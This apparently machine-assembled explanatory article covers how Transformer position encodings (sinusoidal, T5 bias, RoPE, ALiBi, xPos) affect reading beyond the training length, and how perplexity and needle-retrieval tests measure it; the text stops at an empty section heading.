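# Can position encodings let Transformers read past their training length, and why is further training still needed?

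## How Transformers represent word order, and how reading past the training length is tested

A Transformer is a neural network that reads a whole text at once and relates its words to one another through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translation, and today's large language models descend from it. Developers train such a model on texts up to a maximum length, the training length (L below), and the model usually predicts worse on longer texts. Much of the research on this problem concerns the position encoding, the part of the design that represents each word's position. Since 2021 researchers have proposed a series of encodings, hoping that a model trained on short texts would also work on long ones.

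### Attention and the missing order

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The program then replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model uses these vectors to compute, at every position in the text, a probability for each token that might come next.

Tokens influence one another only in the attention layers. There the network multiplies each vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how relevant the other token is. The value carries the content that the layer passes on. For the token at place i and a token at place j, with queries and keys of d entries, the steps are

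$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The middle step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. Vaswani and colleagues divide the products by √d because very large products push the softmax into a range where training makes little progress. The sums run only over positions up to i. This restriction, called the causal mask, excludes later tokens, so one pass over a training text can predict the next token at every position without seeing it. A layer runs several such calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and a model stacks many layers.

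In these formulas, i and j only label positions. Without the mask, shuffling the tokens would not change the output for any token, so the layer would compute the same vector for "dog" in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes attention as an operation on sets. The causal mask provides a little information about order because it distinguishes earlier tokens from later ones, and *Length Extrapolation of Transformers* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that models can learn something about position from the mask alone. Most designs still add an explicit position signal.

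### Four ways to supply order

The simplest remedy is a table. For each place i up to some maximum the model learns a vector $p_i$ and adds it to the vector of whatever token stands there:

$$x_i' = x_i + p_i$$

*Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) lists BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 among the models that use learned absolute positions. A position table with 1,024 rows has no row for token 1,025, so the method cannot represent positions beyond the table.

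Vaswani and colleagues preferred to compute $p_i$ from a formula. They grouped its entries in pairs and gave pair r the frequency $\theta_r = 10000^{-2r/d}$, where d is here the length of the whole token vector:

$$p_i = (\sin i\theta_0,\ \cos i\theta_0,\ \sin i\theta_1,\ \cos i\theta_1,\ \dots)$$

Each sine and cosine pair behaves like the hand of a clock. The fastest hand completes a turn in about six tokens, and the slowest takes up to 63,000. The fast hands distinguish neighbouring tokens, while the slow ones distinguish distant stretches of text. Moving k tokens along turns each hand by a fixed angle, regardless of the starting position, so Vaswani and colleagues expected the model to learn relative distances easily. The learned table did about as well in their tests, but they chose the sine version because it "may allow the model to extrapolate" to sequences longer than those in training.

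Both of these schemes are absolute: they mark each token with its own place. In language it often matters more how far apart two words stand, and relative encodings work with that distance directly. T5, the model that Raffel and colleagues built at Google, adds nothing to the token vectors. Each head instead learns a small set of numbers and adds one of them to the attention score:

$$s_{ij}' = s_{ij} + b_{\text{bucket}(i-j)}$$

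A head has 32 such numbers, one per bucket of distances. According to *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2023), T5's encoder, which attends both forwards and backwards, uses 16 buckets for each direction. Distances below eight each have their own bucket, larger ones share buckets that widen logarithmically, and all distances beyond 128 tokens share the last one. A single layer therefore cannot use position to distinguish a distance of 200 tokens from one of 2,000. Raffel and colleagues note that later layers can still become sensitive to longer distances by combining local information from earlier layers.

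Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, keeps the clock hands but moves them into the attention layers. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed it. Take one pair of entries from a query at place i and treat it as a point in a plane. RoPE rotates that point by the angle iθ, and it rotates the matching pair from a key at place j by jθ. If R(φ) stands for a rotation by the angle φ, the dot product becomes

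$$(R(i\theta)\,q)^\top (R(j\theta)\,k) = q^\top R(i\theta)^\top R(j\theta)\,k = q^\top R((j-i)\theta)\,k$$

The transpose undoes the rotation by iθ, leaving a rotation by the difference between the two angles. The score therefore depends on the contents of the two vectors and the distance between their places. A query at place 7 and a key at place 3 give the same score as the same vectors at places 1,007 and 1,003. This holds for every pair of entries, each with its own frequency $\theta_r = b^{-2r/d}$, where d is the number of entries in a query and b, the base, was originally 10,000. The value vectors are not rotated.

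Su and colleagues list the weakening of the link between tokens with distance as a property of RoPE. Li cautions that this is a tendency over many frequencies, not a guarantee for a particular query and key, because each pair of dimensions contributes a sine and a cosine of the distance, which rise and fall. According to Li, most open language models have adopted RoPE since 2022, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. Most attempts to lengthen the input of an existing model therefore start from RoPE.

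### Why a formula for any length is not enough

All of these schemes except the learned table can be computed past L. Sines, rotations and T5's last bucket are defined even for a distance of a million tokens. A Transformer layer's functions also accept any number of input vectors, as Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) observe in *Train Short, Test Long*, so a program given 100,000 tokens will run if it has enough memory. But training adjusted the matrices that produce the queries and keys using only examples in which tokens were less than L apart, so the scores at greater distances had no effect on training. Past L, RoPE's slower pairs reach angles that did not occur in training.

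T5's bias avoids such unfamiliar inputs because it puts a distance of 5,000 in the same bucket as a distance of 200. But the softmax weights must still sum to one, so a longer input spreads them over more tokens, an effect called attention dilution. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points higher than all the others, which score the same. Among 1,000 tokens it receives $e^5/(e^5+999)$, or about 13% of the weight. Among 10,000 tokens it receives about 1.5%.

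Press and colleagues trained versions of a 16-layer model that differed only in their position method, using 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and L = 512. The sinusoidal model's predictions improved with up to 20 tokens beyond L, held steady up to 50 and then deteriorated. With RoPE, predictions improved for up to 200 extra tokens, and with the T5 bias for up to 600. The sinusoidal encoding had not fulfilled the hope of 2017, but the thirtyfold difference in how far predictions kept improving gave some reason to think that a better method might.

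### Why developers train on short texts

Zero-shot extension means running a model on inputs longer than L without training it on texts of that length, though the position formula may be changed. Fine-tuning means any further training of a trained model, whether a short run on longer texts or training on a single task. Continued pretraining usually involves more training than fine-tuning, and the model keeps learning to predict the next token, as it did originally, but here mostly on longer texts. For example, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, trained models on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, continued training at 32,000, and then extended some of them to 128,000.

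Developers widely train models on short sequences and add a stage of training on long ones afterwards because, according to Qiao and colleagues, long sequences require so much computation. Attention compares each token's query with the key of every earlier token, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 32,000 tokens takes 64 times as many query-key products as one of 4,000, or eight times as many per token. Computation in the rest of the network grows only in proportion to the length, so the total grows less steeply than attention alone. A position encoding that let a model read long texts after training only on short ones would make the later stage unnecessary.

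### Perplexity

To find out whether an encoding does this, researchers most often turn to perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid \text{preceding tokens})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some papers report the average negative log-likelihood per token without exponentiating it and still call it perplexity, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

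On long documents, the result also depends on how the evaluator splits the text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a model that accepts 2,048 tokens. The evaluator feeds in two full pieces and a remainder. The first tokens of each piece are hard to predict because little or nothing precedes them, and longer pieces contain proportionally fewer such tokens. Perplexity can therefore fall as inputs grow even when the model does not use distant text. A sliding-window evaluation, described in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), removes this advantage of longer pieces because the model predicts each token from the same number of tokens just before it, except near the start of the document. This matters for ALiBi, the encoding that Press and colleagues went on to propose.

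### Needle retrieval and RULER

Needle retrieval is a more direct test. The tester plants a fact somewhere in a long stretch of irrelevant text and asks the model for it at the end. The passkey version, from *Landmark Attention* (Mohtashami and Jaggi, 2023), hides a random number between 1 and 50,000 at a random place among filler sentences. The model can't get the number from general knowledge, or from the last few sentences unless the number happens to be there.

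Finding a single needle is still easy, so *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) provides 13 synthetic tasks whose length and difficulty the tester can set. Some include decoys of the same form as the needle, and in the extreme version the whole text consists of decoys. In others, the model has to find several needles at once. In variable tracking, statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 are scattered through irrelevant text, and the model has to name every variable with the value 12345. In further tasks, it has to find the most frequent words in a long list or answer a question about one paragraph among many unrelated ones.

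Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on 500 examples per task at each length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They counted a length as effective if a model's average score there beat that of Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, at 4,000 tokens. This threshold is arbitrary but the same for every model. All 17 had claimed context lengths of at least 32,000 tokens, and nearly all found a single needle almost perfectly, but only half met the threshold at 32,000. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now of historical interest, but the result is still a good reason not to base claims about long texts on a single-needle test.

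### Flat perplexity and a lost fact

A small calculation shows how a model can have good perplexity but fail at retrieval. Suppose a model has L = 1,000 and, on longer texts, ignores all but the last 1,000 tokens. It receives a text of 10,000 tokens in which the code of a safe, 4917, appears near the beginning and again as the last four tokens, one digit each. Assume that the other tokens have an average negative log-probability of 2.0, and that the model needs only the nearest 1,000 tokens to reach that figure. It can only guess the last four digits, so each has a negative log-probability of ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Its perplexity is 7.39, compared with 7.38 for a model that reads everything and recalls the code with certainty. The windowed model's perplexity would still be 7.39 on a million tokens, even though it would give the right code only once in 10,000 tries.

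Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, built a system much like this. StreamingLLM keeps the most recent tokens plus the first four of the text. It keeps the first four because trained models put a large share of their attention on them, whatever they contain. Llama-2-13B's perplexity on a book was 5.40 with them and 5,158 without them. With both kept, perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens. Xiao and colleagues then asked the system for facts at increasing distances while it had room for 2,048 tokens. Accuracy was 86% for facts 460 tokens back, 75% at 1,840 and zero at 2,300. With room for 16,384 tokens, accuracy fell to zero at a greater distance, but it was only 28.5% at 13,800 tokens, even though the fact was still inside the window.

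Xiao and colleagues say that their method does not lengthen a model's memory. They distinguish between running on long text, widening the context window and making good use of what the window contains, and warn that progress on one need not bring progress on another. LM-Infinite, another method built on a local window, could run on long text but made poor use of it. In the tests reported in *LongHeads* (2024), it had low perplexity at 32,000 tokens but found only about 10% of the passkeys.

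A model limited to a local window can get better perplexity than models that read far more. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, scored Llama-2-7B on 50 books while it saw only the previous 4,000 tokens. Converted to ordinary perplexity, its score was 6.9. Three long-input models read pieces of 76,000 tokens and got 6.5, 7.4 and 7.9. Of these three, the one with the best perplexity was the worst at looking up one entry among 3,200 lines, with 6.5% correct against 48.5% and 38%. The comparison slightly favours Llama 2, because its window gave nearly every token a full 4,000 tokens of context while the others began each piece with none, but this affects only about one token in twenty. More importantly, three models that differ in more than their handling of length are weak evidence for the paper's claim that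 perplexity and understanding do not correlate at all.

A later survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), reports that when researchers extended one base model, Llama-2-7B, by several methods, perplexity on government reports did track scores on needle retrieval and RULER. Perplexity seems safer for ranking variants of one model than for comparing different models. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to averaging over all tokens, which hides poor predictions on the few that need distant text. Their alternative, LongPPL, uses a reference model to select those tokens. In the version that Qiao and colleagues use, a token qualifies if the reference model's negative log-probability for it is below 2 given the full text and at least 2 points higher given only a local stretch of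 4,000 tokens. If such tokens made up 1.5% of a text and a model's negative log-probability rose by 2 on each of them, its ordinary perplexity would rise by only about 3%.

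## ALiBi: a fixed penalty for distance

ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", represents word order only by having every attention head lower its score for a token in proportion to how far back the token is. It adds no position vectors to the tokens and leaves queries, keys and values unchanged. Press and colleagues designed it because the T5 bias, which worked best among the older encodings past the training length L, slowed training badly.

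### The formula and the slopes

For a query at place i and a key at place j, the new score is

$$s_{ij}' = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(i-j)$$

The slope m differs from head to head and stays fixed during training. A model with eight heads uses 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. With n heads, head number h gets $2^{-8h/n}$, so the flattest slope is 1/256 however many heads there are. Inside the softmax, subtracting m(i − j) multiplies a token's weight, before normalisation, by $e^{-m(i-j)}$. For three of the eight slopes the factors are:

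| Distance in tokens | Slope 1/2 | Slope 1/16 | Slope 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0003 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| 128 | about 10⁻²⁸ | 0.0003 | 0.61 |
| 1,024 | about 10⁻²²² | about 10⁻²⁸ | 0.018 |
| 8,192 | effectively zero | about 10⁻²²² | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

The head with the steepest penalty gives almost no weight to tokens beyond the last dozen. The head with the flattest penalty still gives some weight to a token 1,024 places back, where the factor is e⁻⁴, but at 8,192 places the factor is e⁻³². These factors assume that tokens have equal content scores, and a token that matches the query well can offset part of the penalty.

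Press and colleagues chose the slopes by hand after trying about ten sets. The best sets had slopes between 0 and 1, mostly close to 0. When they let the model learn its slopes, it did not extrapolate well. They selected the set using Wikipedia text and kept it for books and for a much larger web corpus. In code, the penalties go into the matrix that already holds the causal mask, so the layer performs no extra operations.

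### Perplexity past the training length

Press and colleagues first put ALiBi into the 16-layer Wikipedia model on which they had tested the older encodings. They trained it on 512 tokens at a time, cut the validation text into longer and longer pieces, and scored each piece separately. Perplexities for the four encodings, all with L = 512, were:

| Length of piece | Sinusoidal | RoPE | T5 bias | ALiBi |
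|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20.05 | 20.07 | 19.65 | 19.73 |
| 1,012 | 43.54 | 21.37 | 18.79 | 18.73 |
| 3,512 | 178.97 | 35.54 | 22.91 | 18.40 |
| 15,512 | 406.01 | 79.25 | out of memory | 18.31 |

At 3,072 tokens, six times the training length, ALiBi's perplexity was also 18.40. A sinusoidal model trained on 3,072-token sequences did slightly worse at that length, with 18.67. An ALiBi model trained on 3,072-token sequences did better than both, with 17.60.

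A larger test used models with 1.3 billion parameters and 461 gigabytes of text. The ALiBi model trained on 512 tokens improved from a perplexity of 9.79 to 9.30 at 1,024 tokens, then rose to 9.54 at 2,048. The one trained on 1,024 tokens improved from 9.16 to 8.92 at 2,048. Both did best at about twice their training length and got somewhat worse after that, though perplexity stayed reasonable up to 10,000 tokens. Sinusoidal models of the same size got worse as soon as the input exceeded their training length.

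This test produced the paper's headline result. At 2,048 tokens, an ALiBi model trained on 1,024 had a perplexity of 8.92, compared with 9.01 for a sinusoidal model trained on the full 2,048. Both models trained for the same number of hours, but the sinusoidal model completed fewer updates in that time. When both completed 50,000 updates, the sinusoidal model scored 8.83, about 1% better than ALiBi. ALiBi therefore saved some training time here but did not improve on training at the full length.

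### The early token curse

All these figures come from text cut into separate pieces, so some of the gain may only reflect the fact that longer pieces have a smaller share of tokens near the start. Those tokens have little context before them, which raises perplexity, an effect Press and colleagues call the early token curse. In pieces of 1,000 tokens, 10% of predictions have 100 tokens of context or fewer, compared with 5% in pieces of 2,000 tokens. But the average article in the Wikipedia corpus has about 3,600 tokens, so the model could also have been using patterns that span more than 512 tokens.

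To separate the two explanations, they ran a sliding-window evaluation with a stride of one: the window moves along by a single token per pass and they score only that token, which removes the early token curse almost completely. The models with L = 512 then scored:

| Window length | Sinusoidal | T5 bias | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 18.35 | 17.92 | 17.98 |
| 1,024 | 204.42 | 18.51 | 17.92 |
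| 2,048 | 306.19 | 22.62 | 18.28 |
| 3,072 | 360.12 | 30.77 | 18.30 |

ALiBi's gain disappeared, and the model predicted slightly worse with six times as much text before each token than with 512 tokens. Its best score on separate long pieces, 18.31, is also worse than the 17.98 the same model reached when it saw at most 512 tokens at once.

The distant text did contain useful information. An ALiBi model trained on 3,072 tokens reached 16.96 in the same sliding-window test at that length, more than a point better than the model trained on 512. Longer training sequences may have helped in other ways too, but the most likely explanation is that a model must be trained on long contexts before it can benefit from them.

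Press and colleagues conclude that, past the training length, ALiBi "might not be using contexts longer than the ones it was trained on", and that the earlier gains came from a weaker early token curse. They still consider the method worthwhile. A model trained on short texts can score a long one quickly but inaccurately by cutting it into pieces, or accurately but slowly by sliding a window along it. ALiBi comes close to the sliding window's accuracy in a single pass. In *Exploring Transformer Extrapolation*, Qin, Zhong and Deng (2023) found that sliding-window inference took 44 times as long as scoring separate pieces, averaged over windows of 16 to 512 tokens, while ALiBi took no longer than separate pieces.

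### ALiBi as a soft window

*Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2022) helped explain why perplexity stays flat by comparing ALiBi with windowed attention, in which each token attends only to the w tokens up to and including itself. Information can still travel further from layer to layer, but in a model with R layers it can cover at most about wR tokens, the theoretical receptive field. If the training length L is larger than wR, training has covered every distance the model uses, so longer texts can't disrupt its predictions.

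Chi and colleagues trained 12-layer models on 512 tokens and found that perplexity on scientific papers stayed flat up to 8,192 tokens with windows as wide as 100, although the limit should have been 42. To find out why, they measured how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each input token, and counted how many of the most recent tokens account for 99% of the total response. This count, the empirical receptive field, was below 512 tokens for windows of 100 or less. With a window of 160 it was 1,024, and perplexity rose from 6.4 at 512 tokens to 67 at 1,024. When they retrained the 160-token version on 1,024 tokens, perplexity held steady at 6.2. This is good evidence that extrapolation depends on whether the training length covers the receptive field.

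ALiBi's slopes work in much the same way. When Chi and colleagues made all of them eight times steeper, perplexity levelled off by 1,024 tokens, but at a worse value. With slopes 64 times flatter, perplexity rose from 5.7 at 512 tokens to 94 at 2,048. The standard slopes lie between these extremes. Chi and colleagues tested them by scoring the same final tokens each time and varying only the amount of preceding text, which rules out the early token curse. ALiBi's perplexity on the papers rose from 5.25 with 512 tokens to 5.58 with 2,048, and was still 5.58 with 8,192. It rose by 3% on web pages and 6% on computer code.

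They also ran the models with only the keys and values of the last 2,048 tokens in memory. On texts of up to 16,384 tokens, this changed ALiBi's perplexity by at most 0.01, so the older tokens made almost no difference to its predictions.

Su Jianlin (苏剑林), who derived RoPE, concluded in *Road to Transformer Upgrade* (2023) that letting each token attend only to the latest L tokens prevents both unfamiliar distances and attention dilution in any model with a relative encoding, without retraining. Su calls this mask a "super baseline" because most methods designed for extrapolation hardly improve on it, and treats ALiBi as a smoothed version of the same mask. Su also doubts that ALiBi is a position encoding, because a penalty that depends only on distance doesn't distinguish left from right. It works in language models because the causal mask hides all tokens to the right.

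### The convergent sum and its price

Qin and colleagues turned the comparison with a window into a theorem. Let $o_i$ be a head's output at place i, and $o_i^{(w)}$ the output it would give if it could see only the latest w tokens. Write $C_i$ for the sum of all the weights before normalisation and $C_i^{(w)}$ for the part that belongs to the latest w tokens. If no query, key or value vector is longer than some limit l, then

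$$\lVert o_i - o_i^{(w)} \rVert \le 2l\left(1 - \frac{C_i^{(w)}}{C_i}\right)$$

The right-hand side is small when the older tokens hold little of the weight. Each weight is a content factor, which the limit on queries and keys keeps below a constant, times a bias factor that depends only on distance. If the bias factors add up to a finite sum over an infinitely long text, the share of the distant tokens shrinks to nothing as w grows, and a wide enough window gives nearly the same output as the full text. For ALiBi the sum is a geometric series:

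$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} e^{-mt} = \frac{1}{1-e^{-m}} \approx \frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{2}$$

At slope 1/256, the sum is about 256. If all content scores are equal, an infinitely long text therefore has as much total weight in the head with the smallest slope as 256 tokens with no distance penalty, and the most recent 1,024 tokens account for 98% of that weight. The proof shows that ALiBi is stable on long inputs because very distant text has almost no effect, which also limits how far back the model can use information.

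In experiments with L = 512 and inputs of up to 9,216 tokens, perplexity stayed stable with biases whose sum converges, such as 1/n², but not with 1/n or 1/(n ln n), whose sums grow without limit. Qin and colleagues take this as evidence that convergence is necessary as well as sufficient.

The results of Chi and colleagues count against both parts of that view. Their flattened slopes still give a geometric series with a finite sum, yet perplexity exploded. The theorem guarantees only that some window is wide enough, and for very flat slopes that window is much longer than 512 tokens. Conversely, they tested a bias that falls with the logarithm of distance. In its flattest head, the weights shrink like $(1+t)^{-0.825}$, which has an infinite sum, but perplexity on the papers was 5.33 at 512 tokens, 5.13 at 1,024 and 5.45 at 8,192. The share of a head's weight that falls beyond L is a more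 useful measure than convergence. For slope 1/256 and equal content scores, that share is at most 14% when L = 512 and 0.03% when L = 2,048.

Content scores are not equal, of course, and a strong match can reach further. Suppose one token at distance D scores s points above all the others in the flattest head. To receive half of the weight in a long text, it needs

$$s \approx \frac{D}{256} + \ln 256 \approx \frac{D}{256} + 5.5$$

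The required lead is 9.5 points at 1,024 tokens and 37.5 at 8,192. Without the penalty, a head would need only 9 points among 8,192 tokens. Each additional point extends the reach by 256 tokens, so a model could overcome the limit with high enough scores. But a model trained on 512-token texts needs only 7.5 points to reach from one end to the other, so training does not require a lead of 37.5.

Computer arithmetic sets a further limit because very small attention weights round to exactly zero, as Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Attention Goes Blind*. With equal content scores, this happens after 124 tokens in the head with the steepest penalty in a 16-head model, and after about 22,000 in the head with the flattest. For a query at position 2,048, about 36% of all the weights are zero. They also trained small models in which the penalty stopped growing just before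 the weights would round to zero. The results hardly changed, presumably because the lost weights had been too small to matter.

Information can also travel beyond a single head's reach by passing through several layers. Schröder and colleagues trained a 30-layer model with 148 million parameters whose slopes were so steep that no head could attend further back than 512 tokens. Within its training length of 2,048 tokens, the model still found passkeys about as well as one with standard slopes. Depth also helped models with standard slopes. At a roughly constant number of parameters, their average passkey score within the training length was 0.58 with 15 layers and 0.91 with 45.

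Another weakness is that long inputs produce larger penalties than the model saw in training. With L = 512, the flattest head subtracts at most 2 points in training, but up to 32 at 8,192 tokens. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) tests training on randomly sampled positions, which exposes the model to large penalties during training. This improved ALiBi on all of the paper's synthetic tasks, but on several of them, including copying and addition, it still did worse than a model with no position encoding.

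### Biases that level off

Some additive biases do let a model use text beyond L. KERPLE, an earlier proposal from Chi and colleagues' group, subtracts $r_1 \ln(1 + r_2 t)$ at distance t, with both constants learned, so the penalty grows more and more slowly. On the scientific papers, its perplexity fell from 5.22 with 512 tokens of context to 4.83 with 2,048, and was 4.90 with 8,192. The scored tokens were the same throughout, so the improvement of about 7% must have come from the extra text. Sandwich, which Chi and colleagues built from the products of sinusoidal position vectors, improved by about 5% at 2,048 tokens but had lost the gain by 8,192. The T5 bias also improved at first but was clearly worse by 8,192.

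Chi and colleagues suggest that these encodings treat distant tokens almost alike, and that a model can learn within 512 tokens to average over them. When it has to average over many more, the noise returns. With ALiBi's linear penalty, by contrast, a head either cuts off distant tokens or has a receptive field longer than its training text. This explanation fits the curves, but Chi and colleagues did not test it separately.

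### Models trained with ALiBi

The largest open model with ALiBi is BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Schröder and colleagues' list of ALiBi models also includes MosaicML's MPT-7B, BloombergGPT, Baichuan-13B and the Arabic-English Jais family. Nearly all use the original slopes. BLOOM, BloombergGPT and MPT-7B were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and Baichuan-13B on sequences of 4,096.

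Developers who wanted ALiBi models with longer windows trained them on longer sequences. BTLM-3B was trained on 8,192-token sequences, and the 30-billion-parameter Jais model has versions for 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. MosaicML fine-tuned MPT-7B on 65,536-token sequences to make StoryWriter, a version for long fiction. If ALiBi extrapolated reliably, the original MPT-7B, trained on 2,048-token sequences, could have handled long fiction without further training.

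Tests of the published models support the developers' account. Schröder and colleagues ran BLOOM-560M, Falcon-RW-7B and MPT-7B, all trained on 2,048 tokens, on web documents of up to 8,192 tokens. Perplexity rose very slowly at first, then began to spike at around 3,000 tokens, and all three models retrieved far fewer planted facts beyond the training length than within it. The researchers could not establish what caused the spikes. By contrast, *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) reports a small ALiBi model whose perplexity was 23.87 at 512 tokens and 22.84 at 65,536. ALiBi evidently does not keep perplexity flat in every model.

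In BLOOM, many of the heads with the longest reach don't seem to use it. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, examined four versions of the model and found that 31% to 44% of heads put most of their attention on the first token. Schallon attributes this to the steepest distance penalties, but by the paper's own slope formula, the affected heads are mainly those with the flattest slopes. The attention sink that Xiao and colleagues described is a likelier explanation, because in a short prompt only a head with a flat slope can reach back to the first token from every position.

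Such heads may still be essential. When Schröder and colleagues switched off the two flattest of the nine heads in each layer of their own small model, it no longer found any planted facts, even within the training length. Switching off the steepest head had the same effect, while switching off the middle one did little harm. A model apparently needs some heads for nearby text and others for distant text.

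RoPE has since become the default, and Schröder and colleagues suggest that this is partly because it performed better in later comparisons. The papers and posts they cite for the ALiBi models all first appeared in 2022 or 2023. In 2026 research, ALiBi is mainly a baseline, as in the experiments with random positions, or a starting point for variants.

The most promising variant comes from Schröder and colleagues. They replace the distance t with ln(1 + t), much as KERPLE does but without learned parameters, and choose new slopes to match. In the flattest head, the factor at 8,192 tokens is then about 0.0001 instead of 10⁻¹⁴. They trained models with 148 million parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested retrieval at distances of up to 4,096 tokens. Beyond the training length, average accuracy across distances rose from 0.05 with standard ALiBi to 0.80 on passkey retrieval, and from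 0.13 to 0.67 on retrieving a single needle from a real document. Results varied a good deal between training runs. Adding a cap on the content scores raised passkey accuracy to 0.98 but lowered needle accuracy to 0.58.

Both changes to the formula were necessary. With logarithmic distances and the old slopes, the needle score beyond the training length was only 0.06. Perplexity on held-out text did not reflect the improvement and was about 1% worse than with standard ALiBi. Schröder and colleagues recommend the combination for larger models, but they have not trained one, and their tests stop at twice the training length.

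## xPos: rotation with decay, and a limited window

xPos is a version of RoPE in which the rotating pairs lose influence with distance. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *A Length-Extrapolatable Transformer*, proposed it together with a mask that limits how far back each token can attend. With both in place, perplexity kept falling on texts several times longer than the training length L. Most of that stability comes from the mask, as their own ablations show.

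### An average score that oscillates

Under RoPE, each pair of entries in a query and a key adds a term to the score that varies with the cosine of an angle, and the angle grows with distance. The cosine falls only until the angle reaches half a turn, then rises again. In the fastest pair, a token 3 places back gives cos 3 ≈ −0.99 and a token 6 places back gives cos 6 ≈ 0.96, so this pair favours the more distant token. Sun and colleagues estimate the average score at distance n by adding up the cosines:

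$$g[n] = \sum_{r=0}^{d/2-1} \cos(n\theta_r)$$

The estimate ignores content and treats all pairs as equally strong. The sum drops quickly at first but still swings up and down at distances of thousands of tokens. Sun and colleagues blame these swings for RoPE's failure past L and for slower learning.

They define attention resolution to measure how well attention distinguishes distances. Let s[n] be a model's average score for tokens n places back, and let $p_n$ be the weights that a softmax over these averages would produce. Then

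$$R = \sum_{n=0}^{N} p_n\,(p_n - p_{n+1}), \qquad p_n = \frac{e^{s[n]}}{\sum_{m=0}^{N} e^{s[m]}}$$

A term is positive when the nearer of two neighbouring distances gets more attention, and the factor $p_n$ makes differences count most where attention is strongest. R is therefore high when attention falls off steeply and close to zero when it is spread evenly.

R is an odd measure of oscillation, though. If four distances have weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and all greater distances have zero weight, R is 0.13. Reordering the weights to 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 makes them oscillate, yet R rises to 0.22.

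In models trained with L = 1,024, Sun and colleagues report a resolution of 0.91 for RoPE and 0.98 for xPos at the training length. At 2,048 tokens, resolution falls to 0.08 for RoPE and 0.54 for xPos, but xPos reaches 1.08 with the mask. Because the weights add up to one, the formula cannot give an R above 1, so these figures must be on a different scale. They also correspond only loosely to perplexity. At 2,048 tokens, the sinusoidal model has a higher resolution than RoPE, 0.28, but nearly twice the perplexity.

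### A decay rate for each pair

xPos multiplies each pair of the rotated query at place i by $\zeta_r^{i/B}$ and the matching pair of the rotated key at place j by $\zeta_r^{-j/B}$. In the dot product the two factors combine into one that depends only on distance:

$$\left(\zeta_r^{i/B} R(i\theta_r)\,q\right)^\top \left(\zeta_r^{-j/B} R(j\theta_r)\,k\right) = \zeta_r^{(i-j)/B}\; q^\top R((j-i)\theta_r)\,k$$

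With every ζ equal to 1, this is RoPE. For smaller values the pair's contribution shrinks exponentially with distance. Sun and colleagues tried to find good values by numerical optimisation, but the results depended on the starting point, so they settled on a formula:

$$\zeta_r = \frac{2r/d + \gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

The conference version, also called *A Length-Extrapolatable Transformer* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023), uses γ = 0.4 and B = 512. The fastest pair, r = 0, then has ζ = 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.286. At distance 512 the exponent is 1, so the pair keeps a factor of 0.286. At 2,048 the exponent is 4, which leaves about 0.007. For a head with 64 entries, as in their models, the factors are:

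| Distance in tokens | Fastest pair (r = 0) | Middle pair (r = 16) | Slowest pair (r = 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 512 | 0.286 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 2,048 | 0.007 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| 8,192 | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0009 | 0.70 |

By distance 512, the fastest pair has turned about 81 times, so its angle is a poor guide to how far away a token is. The slowest pair takes about 47,000 tokens to turn once. The decay removes the pairs that cause most of the swings and keeps the ones that still change smoothly. Among neighbouring tokens, all the decay factors are close to 1, so xPos behaves like RoPE.

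The exponent, i − j, is negative for tokens to the right of the query, so their factor would grow without limit with distance. Language models avoid this because the causal mask hides those tokens. However, the factors applied to the keys still grow with position and can overflow. With positions counted from zero, the fastest pair's key factor passes 65,504, the largest number in the common 16-bit format, at around token 4,500. Only differences in position matter, so a program can count from the middle of the text instead, but a long enough text will still exceed the limit.

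### Why the decay does not shut out distant tokens

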